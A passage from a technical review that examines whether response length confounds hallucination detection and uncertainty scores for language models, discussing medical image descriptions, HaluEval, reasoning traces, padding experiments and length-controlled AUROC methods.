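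Length therefore seems to be a modest sign of error in short factual answers, at least for Mistral. The choice of models may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because Santilli and colleagues averaged over four models that did not include Llama. A direct test would collect both bare answers and full sentences from the same models and report refusals separately.

### Long descriptions of medical images

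The evidence looks much stronger for long responses. In *HalluCXR*, six models each answered three queries about 856 chest X-rays, which gave 15,408 outputs. A program searched each output for named medical findings and marked it as false if it reported a finding that was absent or left out one that was present. False outputs averaged 1,297 characters and the others 402. Length alone predicted whether an output was false with an AUROC of 0.782.

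Most of this comes from the difference between the three queries, which were to describe everything visible, to say whether a particular finding was present, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). The next table shows the published results averaged over the six models.

| Query | Outputs marked false | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this finding present? | 33% | 263 |
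| Describe all findings | 87% | 1,284 |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 95% | 1,585 |

A score could ignore the output and depend only on the type of query, with the highest value for a differential diagnosis and the lowest for a question about one finding. Based on the error rates in the table, its AUROC would be about 0.84, compared with 0.782 for length. For one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, it would reach 0.91. The highest AUROC for length in the study's abstract is 0.908.

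This also helps explain two earlier results. Features of the query barely improved on a length-only model, as we would expect if length mostly reflects which query the user asked. And length failed to predict errors on questions about one finding, with an AUROC of 0.449. Differences between models may have pushed the AUROC below 0.5. On these questions, Qwen2-VL's responses averaged 207 characters and were wrong 65 percent of the time, while LLaVA-NeXT's averaged 396 and were wrong 21 percent of the time.

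Users already know what they asked, so length would help them only if it predicted which responses to the same query were wrong. It did not do so for questions about one finding. A model's typical response length is also a poor guide to its reliability. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest open descriptions, averaging 2,084 characters, and 87 percent of them were false. Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions averaged 1,229 characters, and 96 percent were false.

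*HalluCXR* recommends narrow questions as a simple safeguard, because asking about one finding instead of using the open query lowered the error rate by 18 to 75 percentage points across the five text-generating models. However, narrow questions make the task easier as well as the output shorter, so the drop is not evidence that shorter descriptions would be more accurate.

Labels that mark a whole response as wrong for a single error also make length predictive, as with the unsupported passages mentioned earlier. If each statement in a response is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, a response with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability

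$$1 - (1-e)^n.$$

If each statement independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a response contains at least one error is 23 percent for 5 statements and 64 percent for 20. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of response, length would have an AUROC of 0.71 for detecting responses with errors, even though statements in long and short responses are equally reliable. A reader who needs a response without any errors therefore has reason to be more suspicious of longer ones, but length doesn't help in deciding which statements to check.

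### Benchmarks whose wrong answers came from a different writer

In the studies above, a model wrote all the responses and a grader marked them right or wrong. Some benchmarks instead supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the model under test only reads them. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular example from 2023, the right answers come from an existing dataset and are often only a name or a date. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request, usually as full sentences.

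On HaluEval, length alone separates true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.96. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers to each question, the AUROC is only 0.56. The labels in both benchmarks are correct by construction, so labeling errors do not explain the HaluEval result. The 0.96 reflects a difference in length between two sources of text and does not show whether a model writes more when it is wrong.

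A score that rises with length can therefore do very well on HaluEval without detecting whether answers are true. A word count alone has an AUROC above 0.9. Dahlem and colleagues, who use HaluEval to test scores based on attention weights, treat controlling for length as a prerequisite for such tests. *The Illusion of Progress* presents the longer wrong answers in HaluEval as a sign that wordiness and falsehood are fundamentally related. Its results for Llama and Mistral are better evidence for that claim, because those models wrote their own answers.

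### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers make these models by further training an ordinary language model, either rewarding it for correct answers or having it imitate another reasoning model's traces. A long trace might mean that the model tried several approaches and none produced a convincing answer.

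Devic and colleagues tested this by comparing four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5-32B, with the ordinary instruction-following version of that model. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, most of them multiple choice. Another model judged the final answers. The prompts asked for a separate, concise final answer, so the length of the trace was unlikely to affect the label. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across three ways of asking the models to state their confidence.

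| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reasoning training | 0.573 to 0.631 | 0.679 to 0.693 |
| iw-SFT | 0.703 to 0.756 | 0.710 to 0.745 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.738 to 0.754 | 0.691 to 0.747 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.676 to 0.760 |
| R1-Distill | 0.651 to 0.685 | 0.661 to 0.724 |

Devic and colleagues found that trace length was a weak signal of accuracy before reasoning training and roughly as good as stated confidence after it. They conclude that reasoning training "fundamentally alters the relationship between trace length and accuracy".

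Their limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have exaggerated the change, because it should cut off more traces from reasoning models, which write more. Althoubi, who allowed 32,768 tokens, found that a different reasoning model with only 8 billion parameters averaged 9,458 tokens on a set of hard science questions. The limit's effect on the AUROCs depends on how many traces it cut off.

Althoubi disputes the role of reasoning training, finding that length can predict errors without it. The study compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on MATH-500. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the non-reasoning models. The highest AUROC, 0.929, was for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training.

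Two of the comparisons used Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, using the same parameters. Length had a higher AUROC with reasoning than without it for both the smaller model (0.868 against 0.838) and the larger one (0.865 against 0.854). The differences are small, and two pairs are too few to show a general effect. These comparisons also test the effect of writing a reasoning trace, not of reasoning training, because each model has had that training in both modes.

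Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the questions. Length had AUROCs of only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics. In mathematics, a hard problem takes many more steps than an easy one, whether or not the model has had reasoning training. A multiple-choice question about a fact needs few steps, so the responses of a model without such training may all have similar lengths, and length would then do little to distinguish wrong responses from right ones.

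In the study by Devic and colleagues, the models answered the same questions before and after training, so format alone does not explain why the AUROC rose. But the two findings are consistent if reasoning training makes response length vary more on questions where it used to vary little. Another of their results supports this account. When the prompt asked ordinary Qwen2.5 for its five best guesses, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA was 0.759, compared with 0.608 for each of the other two prompts. Changing the prompt thus produced much of the increase that reasoning training did on that dataset.

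Both studies also tested the length signal in other settings. Althoubi compared its AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on four other datasets pooled together, two of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. The pooled AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Althoubi calls length "the least portable signal we measure". Of the four signals compared, length had the largest drop for six models and was within 0.003 of the largest for the other two.

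Length can still separate right answers from wrong ones outside MATH-500, since its highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, was on one of the other mathematics datasets. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because length has no parameters to fit. The drop shows that length separates right from wrong less well in a pool where half the datasets are multiple choice, and that the AUROC on one dataset is a poor predictor of the AUROC on another.

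The training algorithm could also make wrong responses longer. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, divides the reward or penalty for each response by the response's length. A longer wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, so the model may learn to write more when it is failing. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this division. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The division is therefore not necessary for the signal, though both gains are much smaller than those of the larger models.

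The mean trace lengths in this experiment can also be misleading. After GRPO, wrong answers on TriviaQA had a mean trace length of 2,846 characters and right ones 795, but the medians were 836 and 631. A small number of extremely long traces must account for most of the difference in means. A simple limit on length could catch those traces, but length would be much less useful for identifying a typical wrong answer.

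### Do other signals in a trace add anything to length?

Devic and colleagues suggest that trace length works as an uncertainty score because long traces contain more "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" that appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy and the text could easily have continued differently. They counted how often each trace used the 50 words with the highest average entropy. For OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length.

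Counts of almost any feature rise with response length. In the reasoning models, the median correlation between the number of forking tokens and trace length was above 0.8, and summing the two gave an AUROC of 0.739, only 0.011 more than length alone. This result is equally compatible with forking tokens being the cause and length a proxy for them, and with length being the cause and forking tokens the proxy. Althoubi found that a count of hedging words performed below chance after correction for length, which favors the second explanation, at least for one model in mathematics.

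Sequence probability, which itself depends on length, had an average AUROC of 0.744 on the same responses, only 0.016 more than counting tokens.

Agreement between repeated answers did much better than response length in Althoubi's tests. On MATH-500, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC between 0.918 and 0.956 for the Qwen3 models, while length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.868. Agreement takes more computation because it requires eight responses to each question.

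### Question difficulty as a common cause

A correlation between length and error does not show that writing more causes errors, or even that a longer response to a given question is more likely to be wrong, because difficulty can cause both length and error. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with short responses and 10 percent errors, and the other half are hard, with long responses and 50 percent errors. If length is unrelated to error within each group, its AUROC for predicting errors is 0.74 over the whole set but 0.5 within each group.

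Devic and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains why longer traces are wrong more often, using 10,000 mathematics questions whose difficulty had been rated by another language model. Traces for right answers became steadily longer as difficulty rose, so difficulty does affect length. But among questions with the same rating, length still predicted errors better than chance. Questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty, especially for a model other than the one that rated them. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might track trace length more closely.

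Comparing several responses to the same question removes the effect of differences between questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025), a study of training models to reason more briefly, made this comparison with two small reasoning models, which each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. The researchers kept only the problems with both right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,910 for the one with 7 billion.

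Each comparison is between attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the gap. This is the best evidence that trace length carries information about the particular attempt as well as the question. It is weaker evidence of how often length would identify the wrong attempt, because a few traces that never reach an answer can dominate an average, as they seem to on TriviaQA after GRPO. Keeping only problems with mixed results also excludes those the model always gets wrong, where a warning matters most.

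*U-Space* compares median lengths, which are less sensitive than means to extreme values. On its four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the lengths of right and wrong traces still overlapped considerably. The comparison also pooled three models with different typical lengths. If the wordiest model were also the least accurate, pooling would raise the ratio even if length and correctness were unrelated within each model.

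On some tasks, longer responses are wrong no more often than shorter ones, or even less often. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to identify causes and effects in long documents and scored their answers against reference answers using F1. For most models, longer traces went with slightly better results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the quarter of responses with the shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. The correlation was statistically significant for only two models, and below 0.2 for both, so this is weak evidence that longer traces are better, but it does show that they are not worse on every task. A plausible reason is that reading a long document carefully takes many steps, so a short trace may mean that the model missed something.

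The results of Devic and colleagues show a similar reversal. With one of the prompts, on a set of unambiguous factual questions, length had an AUROC of 0.422 for ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, so longer responses were right more often. With the same prompt and questions, length had AUROCs of 0.690 and 0.740 for two reasoning models of that size. Flagging longer responses as riskier would therefore have worked for the reasoning models but done worse than chance for the ordinary one.

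### When length is useful

Response length can help some users find errors even if it only reflects how hard the questions are. Suppose a company receives many questions of unknown difficulty and can pay people to check a tenth of the answers. If long answers are wrong more often, checking the longest ones first will catch more errors than checking at random. The high AUROCs on open-ended mathematics suggest that length would be useful for choosing which answers to check there.

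Length can help a user choose between several answers to one question only if it is related to correctness among those answers, which is the kind of relationship *ShorterBetter* measured. Even then, it may not help much. Althoubi gave each of eight answers a vote and weighted the votes by various confidence signals, including length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset was significantly better than a simple majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and unweighted votes picked the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still change almost no decisions.

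Using length to flag likely errors also requires a separate threshold for each model and task. On MATH-500, the models Althoubi tested averaged between 771 and 6,105 tokens per problem. A rule that flags every response above 3,000 tokens would flag many ordinary solutions from the model with the longest responses and miss most mistakes from the model with the shortest. This may partly explain why *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a score comparing expressions of doubt with signs of self-checking, describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

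Before relying on length, a developer should compute its AUROC on labeled responses from the same model and task, separately for each type of query. The developer should also count refusals and responses that hit the token limit separately, because software can usually recognize both without an uncertainty score. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5 after these separations, length was only identifying the query type, the refusals or the cut-off responses. An AUROC from answers that the model did not write, as in HaluEval, does not show how well length will perform in use.

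## Experiments that change length and keep the content

Hard questions tend to make responses both longer and more likely to be wrong, so a correlation between length and an uncertainty score can't show whether length itself affects the score. Experiments can test this by changing a response's length while keeping the question, the answer and its correctness the same. Any change in the score or the correctness label must then come from the edit.

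Researchers cannot lengthen a response without adding particular words, which have their own probabilities and sometimes their own meaning. The choice of words therefore greatly affects what an experiment can show.

### Repeating sentences

*The Illusion of Progress* duplicated sentences in Mistral's outputs, which made them longer without adding any facts. The AUROC rose on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
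|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The study presents this as evidence that simple repetition can manipulate ROUGE. It does not specify which uncertainty score the researchers used, whether they repeated every output or only some, or whether they recomputed the labels and scores afterwards.

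The score was probably perplexity, because the starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA equal the AUROCs of perplexity under overlap labels, without examples in the prompt. The starting value of 0.842 on SQuAD remains unexplained. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.516 there in the same setting, and none of the nine scores in the appendix has an AUROC of 0.842 for Mistral on SQuAD with either prompt.

Suppose first that the researchers repeated every output and recomputed the overlap labels. Once the word sequence that a response shares with the reference covers the whole reference, repeating the response cannot lengthen that sequence, so each copy only lowers the ROUGE-L F1. The next table gives the longest original response, in words, that can still pass the study's threshold of 0.3.

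| Words in the reference | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

After four repeats, a correct response keeps its "right" label only if it was originally about as short as the reference. Since these are the shortest responses, any score that depends on length can separate them from the rest more easily. The first copy removes the most responses from the "right" group, which fits the finding that it also produced the largest rise in AUROC on every dataset.

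The invented example with 50 short and 50 long responses shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every reference has one word, the short responses have one word and the long ones have three. At first, all the correct responses pass. Repeating each response once lengthens the long ones to six words, and they all fail. This raises the AUROC of length from 0.5 to 0.83, although neither the truth of any answer nor the order of the lengths has changed.

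If the researchers kept the old labels instead, the rise would have to come from the score. Using five copies of every response could not raise the AUROC of length, because it leaves the order of the lengths unchanged. The effect on perplexity is harder to predict. A model may assign a low probability to the first repeat of a sentence, but it can easily predict later copies by continuing the pattern. If the repeats add almost nothing to each response's total negative log-likelihood, five copies divide the logarithm of its perplexity by about five, and the order again stays the same. The order could change if the first repeat is less predictable for some responses than for others.

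A third possibility is that the researchers repeated only some of the outputs. If most of those were wrong, the score could have reached a high AUROC just by detecting repetition. But the study doesn't describe such a selection, and its claim about ROUGE reads more naturally if they repeated all the outputs and recomputed the labels.

The study's other results suggest that it reversed perplexity whenever the AUROC was below 0.5. If it did so here, repetition lowered the unreversed AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.148 to 0.036. Repetition would then have made perplexity look even worse as an uncertainty score, and the reversal would have made this decline appear as an improvement.

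The experiment had no control with judge labels. A judge should give "1813" and five copies of "1813" the same label, so if the rise had disappeared under judge labels, that would have suggested ROUGE caused it. The experiment shows that the test as a whole can be manipulated, but the evidence that the labels are responsible comes mainly from the ROUGE formula.

### Padding the reasoning with counting

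*U-Space* tested the scores separately from the labels. The researchers asked Gemma 4, a reasoning model with 31 billion parameters, 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is. They obtained each answer with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on), kept the same answer after it, and recomputed the scores for 100 lengths, up to 20,000 tokens.

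A check at every length confirmed that the original answer was still the model's most probable answer. The answer's correctness could not change, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added tokens on the scores.

The scores responded in three ways:

| How the score combines tokens | Scores | Response to more counting |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Negative log of sequence probability, TokUR | Rises |
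| Average | Average negative log-probability, mean token entropy, Self-Certainty, DeepConf | Falls toward the value for counting |
| One position | Probability of the first token | Almost constant |
| One position | Alignment with directions for doubt at the end of the reasoning | Changes modestly, then levels off |

TokUR adds up how much the token predictions vary when researchers make small random changes to the model's weights. Self-Certainty and DeepConf both average a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions are. The last score in the table is a component of the study's own method. It measures how closely the model's internal state at the end-of-reasoning marker matches directions associated with words for doubt.

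*U-Space* attributes the pattern to how each score combines tokens. As in the earlier examples of sequence probability and perplexity, each counting token adds a positive amount to a sum but pulls an average toward the value for counting tokens. With enough filler, the average approaches that value regardless of the answer.

The next table gives the sum and average of the negative log-probabilities for two one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, when every filler token has a probability of 0.999.

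| Filler tokens | Sum, doubtful answer | Sum, confident answer | Average, doubtful answer | Average, confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.69 | 1.11 | 0.00169 | 0.00110 |
| 20,000 | 20.70 | 20.12 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |

At equal length, both scores still rank the doubtful answer as more uncertain, but they can reverse that order when the lengths differ. The sum makes the confident answer after 20,000 filler tokens look far more uncertain than the doubtful answer after 1,000, while the average makes the doubtful answer after 20,000 tokens look more certain than the confident one after 1,000.

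*U-Space* reports each score's rank correlation with the number of filler tokens and plots the scores on a scale standardized within each question. These results show how consistently a score changes with length, but not whether the change is large compared with the usual difference in score between right and wrong answers, which determines how much the change would affect AUROC.

The experiment also left out several scores. Semantic entropy and SentenceSAR, which weights sampled answers by their similarity, require sampling new answers, so the answer would no longer be fixed. On such easy questions, the samples in most sets also all had the same meaning. Feature-Gaps needs many more labeled examples than 24 questions can provide. The researchers excluded P(True), which is computed by asking the model whether its own answer is true, because it requires another pass over every padded text.

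Counting works well as filler because it contains no information about the color of snow, but it is much more predictable than real reasoning. A longer trace of real reasoning may contain many uncertain steps, and an average can then rise with length, as the formula for perplexity implies. The experiment therefore shows that length can change these scores without any change in the answer, but the falling averages don't show whether they rise or fall with length in ordinary use.

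Checking that the most probable answer stays the same also has a limit, because that answer's probability can still drop, for example from 0.99 to 0.60. Twenty thousand tokens of irrelevant counting might increase a model's uncertainty about the question, and some of the change in a score could reflect that. Reporting the answer's probability at each length would separate this real change in uncertainty from the direct effect of length on the score.

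A score can pass this test without being useful. The probability of the first token hardly changed with padding because it doesn't depend on the tokens that follow, but its average AUROC on the study's four benchmarks was only 0.533.

### Asking the model for longer answers

Prompts can produce more natural text than repetition or counting. The conference version of *The Illusion of Progress* used four prompts. The first asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and the second for one "in few words". The third gave no instruction about length, and the fourth asked for a detailed and comprehensive answer. The experiment probably used Mistral on TriviaQA with five examples and judge labels, because the accuracy for the first prompt equals the accuracy in that setting.

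| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean length, right answers | Mean length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 0.697 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| In few words | 0.698 | 28.7 | 60.3 |
| No length instruction | 0.634 | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 0.604 | 196.9 | 197.1 |

Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points between the shortest and longest answers. The study's main text concludes that length appears to be a contributing cause of false answers. Its appendix contradicts this, saying that length is "not a direct causal factor" but a consequence of the underlying reasoning. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes responses longer and often more accurate.

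The appendix's claim is closer to what the experiment can support. The researchers intended the prompts to preserve the factual content, but the model wrote a new answer each time, so the content could change. The results show that the choice of prompt changed the accuracy, but not that a given answer becomes less reliable when it has more words. A request for detail also invites more claims, and one false claim may lead the judge to reject the answer.

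A limit on output length may also have lowered accuracy. The median correct response to the briefest prompt had a length of 16, which suggests characters rather than tokens, since the answers were names and places. If so, the "detailed and comprehensive" responses had only about 200 characters, and the middle half of them had between roughly 180 and 213. Free-form responses would normally be longer and vary more in length. If the software cut them off, some may have ended before giving the answer.

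The last two columns show that, with the briefest prompt, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When the prompt asked for detail, the difference disappeared, although more answers were wrong. The study suggests that the model follows an instruction to be brief more reliably when it is confident. If so, longer answers would signal uncertainty when the prompt asks for brevity, and a prompt that makes every answer long would remove that signal. A cut-off would have the same effect, so this explanation needs a test without one.

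The same study also changed the questions instead of the requested length. It rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions to make them more ambiguous, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 0.664 to 0.564. Mean length rose from 29.0 to 48.4 for right answers and from 66.3 to 83.6 for wrong ones. Adding a misleading paragraph before the question also lengthened the answers a little, but accuracy barely changed, at 0.671. Ambiguity, like difficulty, can therefore cause both long answers and errors.

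Other researchers have used prompts to test whether long responses cause mistakes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on 115 problems under three conditions: no length limit, a limit of 50 words for mathematics or 10 for reading comprehension, and an instruction to give only the final answer. The final-answer instruction removes intermediate reasoning as well as words. This may hurt a model that needs those steps, or help one that would otherwise reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one, so a change in accuracy under that instruction would not show the effect of length alone.

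Asking a model to change its wording can also change its answers. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, identified phrases associated with high confidence and told models to avoid or use them. Phi-4 mini's accuracy dropped from 0.660 to 0.245 when it was told to use the phrases, and Qwen2.5's rose from 0.274 to 0.501 when it was told to avoid them. These changes are too large to treat the new responses as the old ones in different words.

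### What a clean experiment needs

An edit that changes a response's length must not change whether the response is true, and people or a program should check this. If a question asks when a book was published, a researcher could lengthen the answer "1813" by putting it in a sentence that restates the question. Adding the author's name would add a claim that could be false. Wrong answers need the same edits as right ones, because a change in length can change their overlap labels too.

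The added text should resemble what the model would write itself. Another language model can rewrite the responses to achieve this, but it may also correct spelling or improve the style. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models (which score responses during training), deals with this by rewriting each text twice. One example tests whether starting a text with a vowel affects its reward. The original text started with a vowel, contained typing errors and had a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite did not start with a vowel and had a reward of −5.6, which suggests an effect of 2 points. But when the rewriter restored the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the difference had come from correcting the errors.

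The same procedure would work for length. A researcher would have a short answer rewritten as a long one, have the long one rewritten as a short one, and compare the two rewrites. Most side effects of rewriting would be present in both, but they cancel only if the rewriter makes similar changes in each direction. An answer may also lose or gain a fact when it is rewritten, so the check on truth is still necessary.

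The effects on the score and on the label also need separate measurements. With an original and a longer version of each response, a researcher can calculate four AUROCs:

| | Labels from the original text | Labels from the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores from the original text** | Starting point | Effect of length on the label |
| **Scores from the longer text** | Effect of length on the score | Both effects together |

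The repetition experiment would have been much easier to interpret with all four measurements. *U-Space* measured the scores but not the labels, which were unnecessary because it kept the answer outside the padded block.

Lengthening a random half of the responses is a better design than lengthening all of them by the same factor, which can leave a score's ranking of the responses unchanged even if the score depends heavily on length. If all the responses originally had the same length, the expected AUROC of length after this change is 0.5 with true correctness labels. A clearly higher AUROC with automatic labels is evidence that length biases those labels.

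Semantic entropy and other scores based on several samples would not change if a researcher edited only the response that receives the label. The researcher would also have to lengthen the samples, keep their meanings fixed and group them again. That would directly test whether long answers with the same meaning end up in separate groups and raise the entropy.

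## Comparing scores among responses of equal length

Suppose a model gives 100 short responses, of which 80 are right, and 100 long ones, of which 20 are right. Suppose also that an uncertainty score rates every long response as more uncertain than every short one. Among responses of the same length, the score's AUROC is 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Over all 200 responses, its AUROC is 0.83.

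The 100 wrong and 100 right responses make 10,000 pairs:

| Wrong response | Right response | Pairs | Ranked correctly by length | Ranked correctly by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | short | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| short | long | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 | 0 |
| short | short | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 | 960 |
| long | long | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 | 960 |
| **All** | | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,320 |

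Length alone has an AUROC of 0.80, because the ties within each group count as half. The score gains only 0.03 on that. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both responses have the same length, the overall AUROC is

$$A = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, *w* is 0.32, the AUROC within groups is 0.60 and the AUROC between groups is 6,400/6,800, or 0.94. Comparing responses of equal length keeps only the AUROC within groups.

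This can reverse the order of two scores. A second score that is unrelated to length and has an AUROC of 0.75 for every kind of pair would look worse overall than the original score, which has 0.83. But a user could rank the responses by length first and use the second score only to order responses of equal length. That would rank 8,800 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88. The same procedure leaves the original score at 0.83.

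Comparing only responses of equal length can also make a score look better. If a score always ranked short responses above long ones, and again had an AUROC of 0.60 within each group, its overall AUROC would be 0.23. Among responses of equal length, it would perform as well as the score with an overall AUROC of 0.83.

### Groups, matched samples and a weighted average

The simplest design is to sort the responses by length, divide them into groups and compute AUROC in each. Agnimo and colleagues used five groups, and *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used ten. Comparing the groups shows whether a score works better on short or long responses. But each group covers a range of lengths, so length can still be slightly predictive within a group. In Agnimo and colleagues' groups, token count had a mean AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, above the chance level of 0.50.

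In a matched sample, researchers keep similar numbers of right and wrong responses at each length and discard the rest. In the example above, they could keep 20 right and 20 wrong responses of each length, for a total of 80 of the original 200. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.50, so computing its AUROC is an easy way to check that the matching worked.

However, an ordinary AUROC on a matched sample still compares short responses with long ones. In the example, half of the 1,600 remaining pairs contain one short and one long response, and the score ranks half of those pairs correctly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.55 on the matched sample, compared with 0.60 among responses of equal length. Matching understates the performance of a score that depends strongly on length unless the researcher also compares only responses of similar length.

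Some researchers control for length when designing the test questions and answers. *U-Space* cites a 2025 benchmark that Heo and colleagues designed to be length-neutral after finding that a model's right and wrong responses differ systematically in length.

The most detailed procedure is the length-controlled AUROC of Dahlem and colleagues. They count the tokens in each response, leaving out the prompt, and divide the responses into *B* bins of equal size. They use the smallest *B* that meets three conditions:

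- Every bin has at least 25 pairs of one right and one wrong response.
- No bin is degenerate, as it would be if all its responses were wrong.
- The rank correlation between score and length stays between −0.10 and 0.10 in every bin.

Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length and keep the difference between the score and the line. They compute an AUROC from these differences and average over the bins:

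$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{LC}} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_{1,b}\,n_{0,b}}{\sum_{b'} n_{1,b'}\,n_{0,b'}},$$

where *n*₁,ᵦ and *n*₀,ᵦ are the numbers of right and wrong responses in bin *b*. Each bin therefore counts in proportion to the pairs it supplies. In the opening example, both bins supply 1,600 pairs and the result is 0.60.

The conditions conflict. More bins make the lengths within each bin more alike but leave fewer responses per bin, and small bins produce correlations by chance. In a bin of 100 responses, a score with no relation to length would still exceed the 0.10 limit about a third of the time. The minimum of 25 pairs is also low. Five right and five wrong responses meet it, and the AUROC of a useless score would then have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The weights limit the harm because such a bin gets little weight compared with larger ones. Dahlem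 and colleagues also varied the number of bins and the correlation limit, and in most settings the ranking of their features stayed similar, with a mean Kendall correlation above 0.75.

Length alone falls to about 0.50 under this procedure on every dataset, but this is not evidence that the bins are narrow enough. The regression step would produce the same result with bins of any width, because a linear regression of length on itself leaves no residual. The regression changes little for a score that meets the correlation limit, since at a correlation of 0.10, length accounts for about 1 percent of the score's variation.

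Biostatisticians use a closely related measure. If a blood marker rises with age in healthy people, and older people are ill more often, the marker's overall AUROC partly reflects age. In 2009 Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe described a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which adjusts the threshold by age so that the same share of healthy people test positive at every age. The area under this curve is the average of the AUROCs at each age, weighted by the number of ill people of that age. For language models, response length replaces age, and wrong responses replace ill people.

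The main difference is how the bins are weighted. Suppose one bin has 50 right and 50 wrong responses and another has 1 right and 99 wrong. Weighting by the number of wrong responses gives the second bin 66 percent of the total weight, although its AUROC depends on a single right response. Weighting by the number of right-wrong pairs gives it 4 percent. Pair weighting makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then mainly reflects performance at lengths where right and wrong responses are both common, which may not be where most of the errors are.

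### Sequence probability and perplexity

Comparing two common scores, negative log sequence probability and log perplexity, checks for an effect of length without grouping responses by length. Log perplexity is negative log sequence probability divided by the number of tokens. The two scores therefore rank responses with the same number of tokens identically, so any difference between their AUROCs must come from pairs of responses with different lengths.

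Agnimo and colleagues report both scores on four tasks. LongWiki asks for long factual answers and PreciseWikiQA for short ones. RAGTruth asks the model to summarize documents, answer questions about them or describe structured data. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the right response is to say that they don't exist. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-13B:

| Task | Token count | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Difference between the two |
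|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

On LongWiki, 99.45 percent of the model's responses stopped at the 256-token limit, so nearly all had the same length, and sequence probability and perplexity have the same AUROC. On the other tasks, the gap between their AUROCs widens as length becomes a better predictor of error. Both scores use the same token probabilities, and the whole gap comes from how they treat length. The bottom row alone therefore does not show that sequence probability measures uncertainty well and perplexity measures it badly.

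The table shows how well each score performs at equal length only for LongWiki. To measure this on RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into five length groups. For Mistral-7B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and between 0.64 and 0.75 in each group. Sequence probability therefore detects errors that length does not. Perplexity should do nearly as well within a narrow length group, even though its overall AUROC for this model is only 0.56.

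For the two Llama models, sequence probability performed near or below chance within the groups. Its overall AUROC of 0.63 for Llama-2-13B must then come mostly from comparisons between short and long responses, for which counting tokens works better. Claim-conditioned probability, a score that checks whether the model's alternative tokens would change the meaning, also worked within the groups for Mistral but not for either Llama model. It is unclear why the models differ, since all three answered the same kinds of questions, people labeled all the responses, and each model scored its own text.

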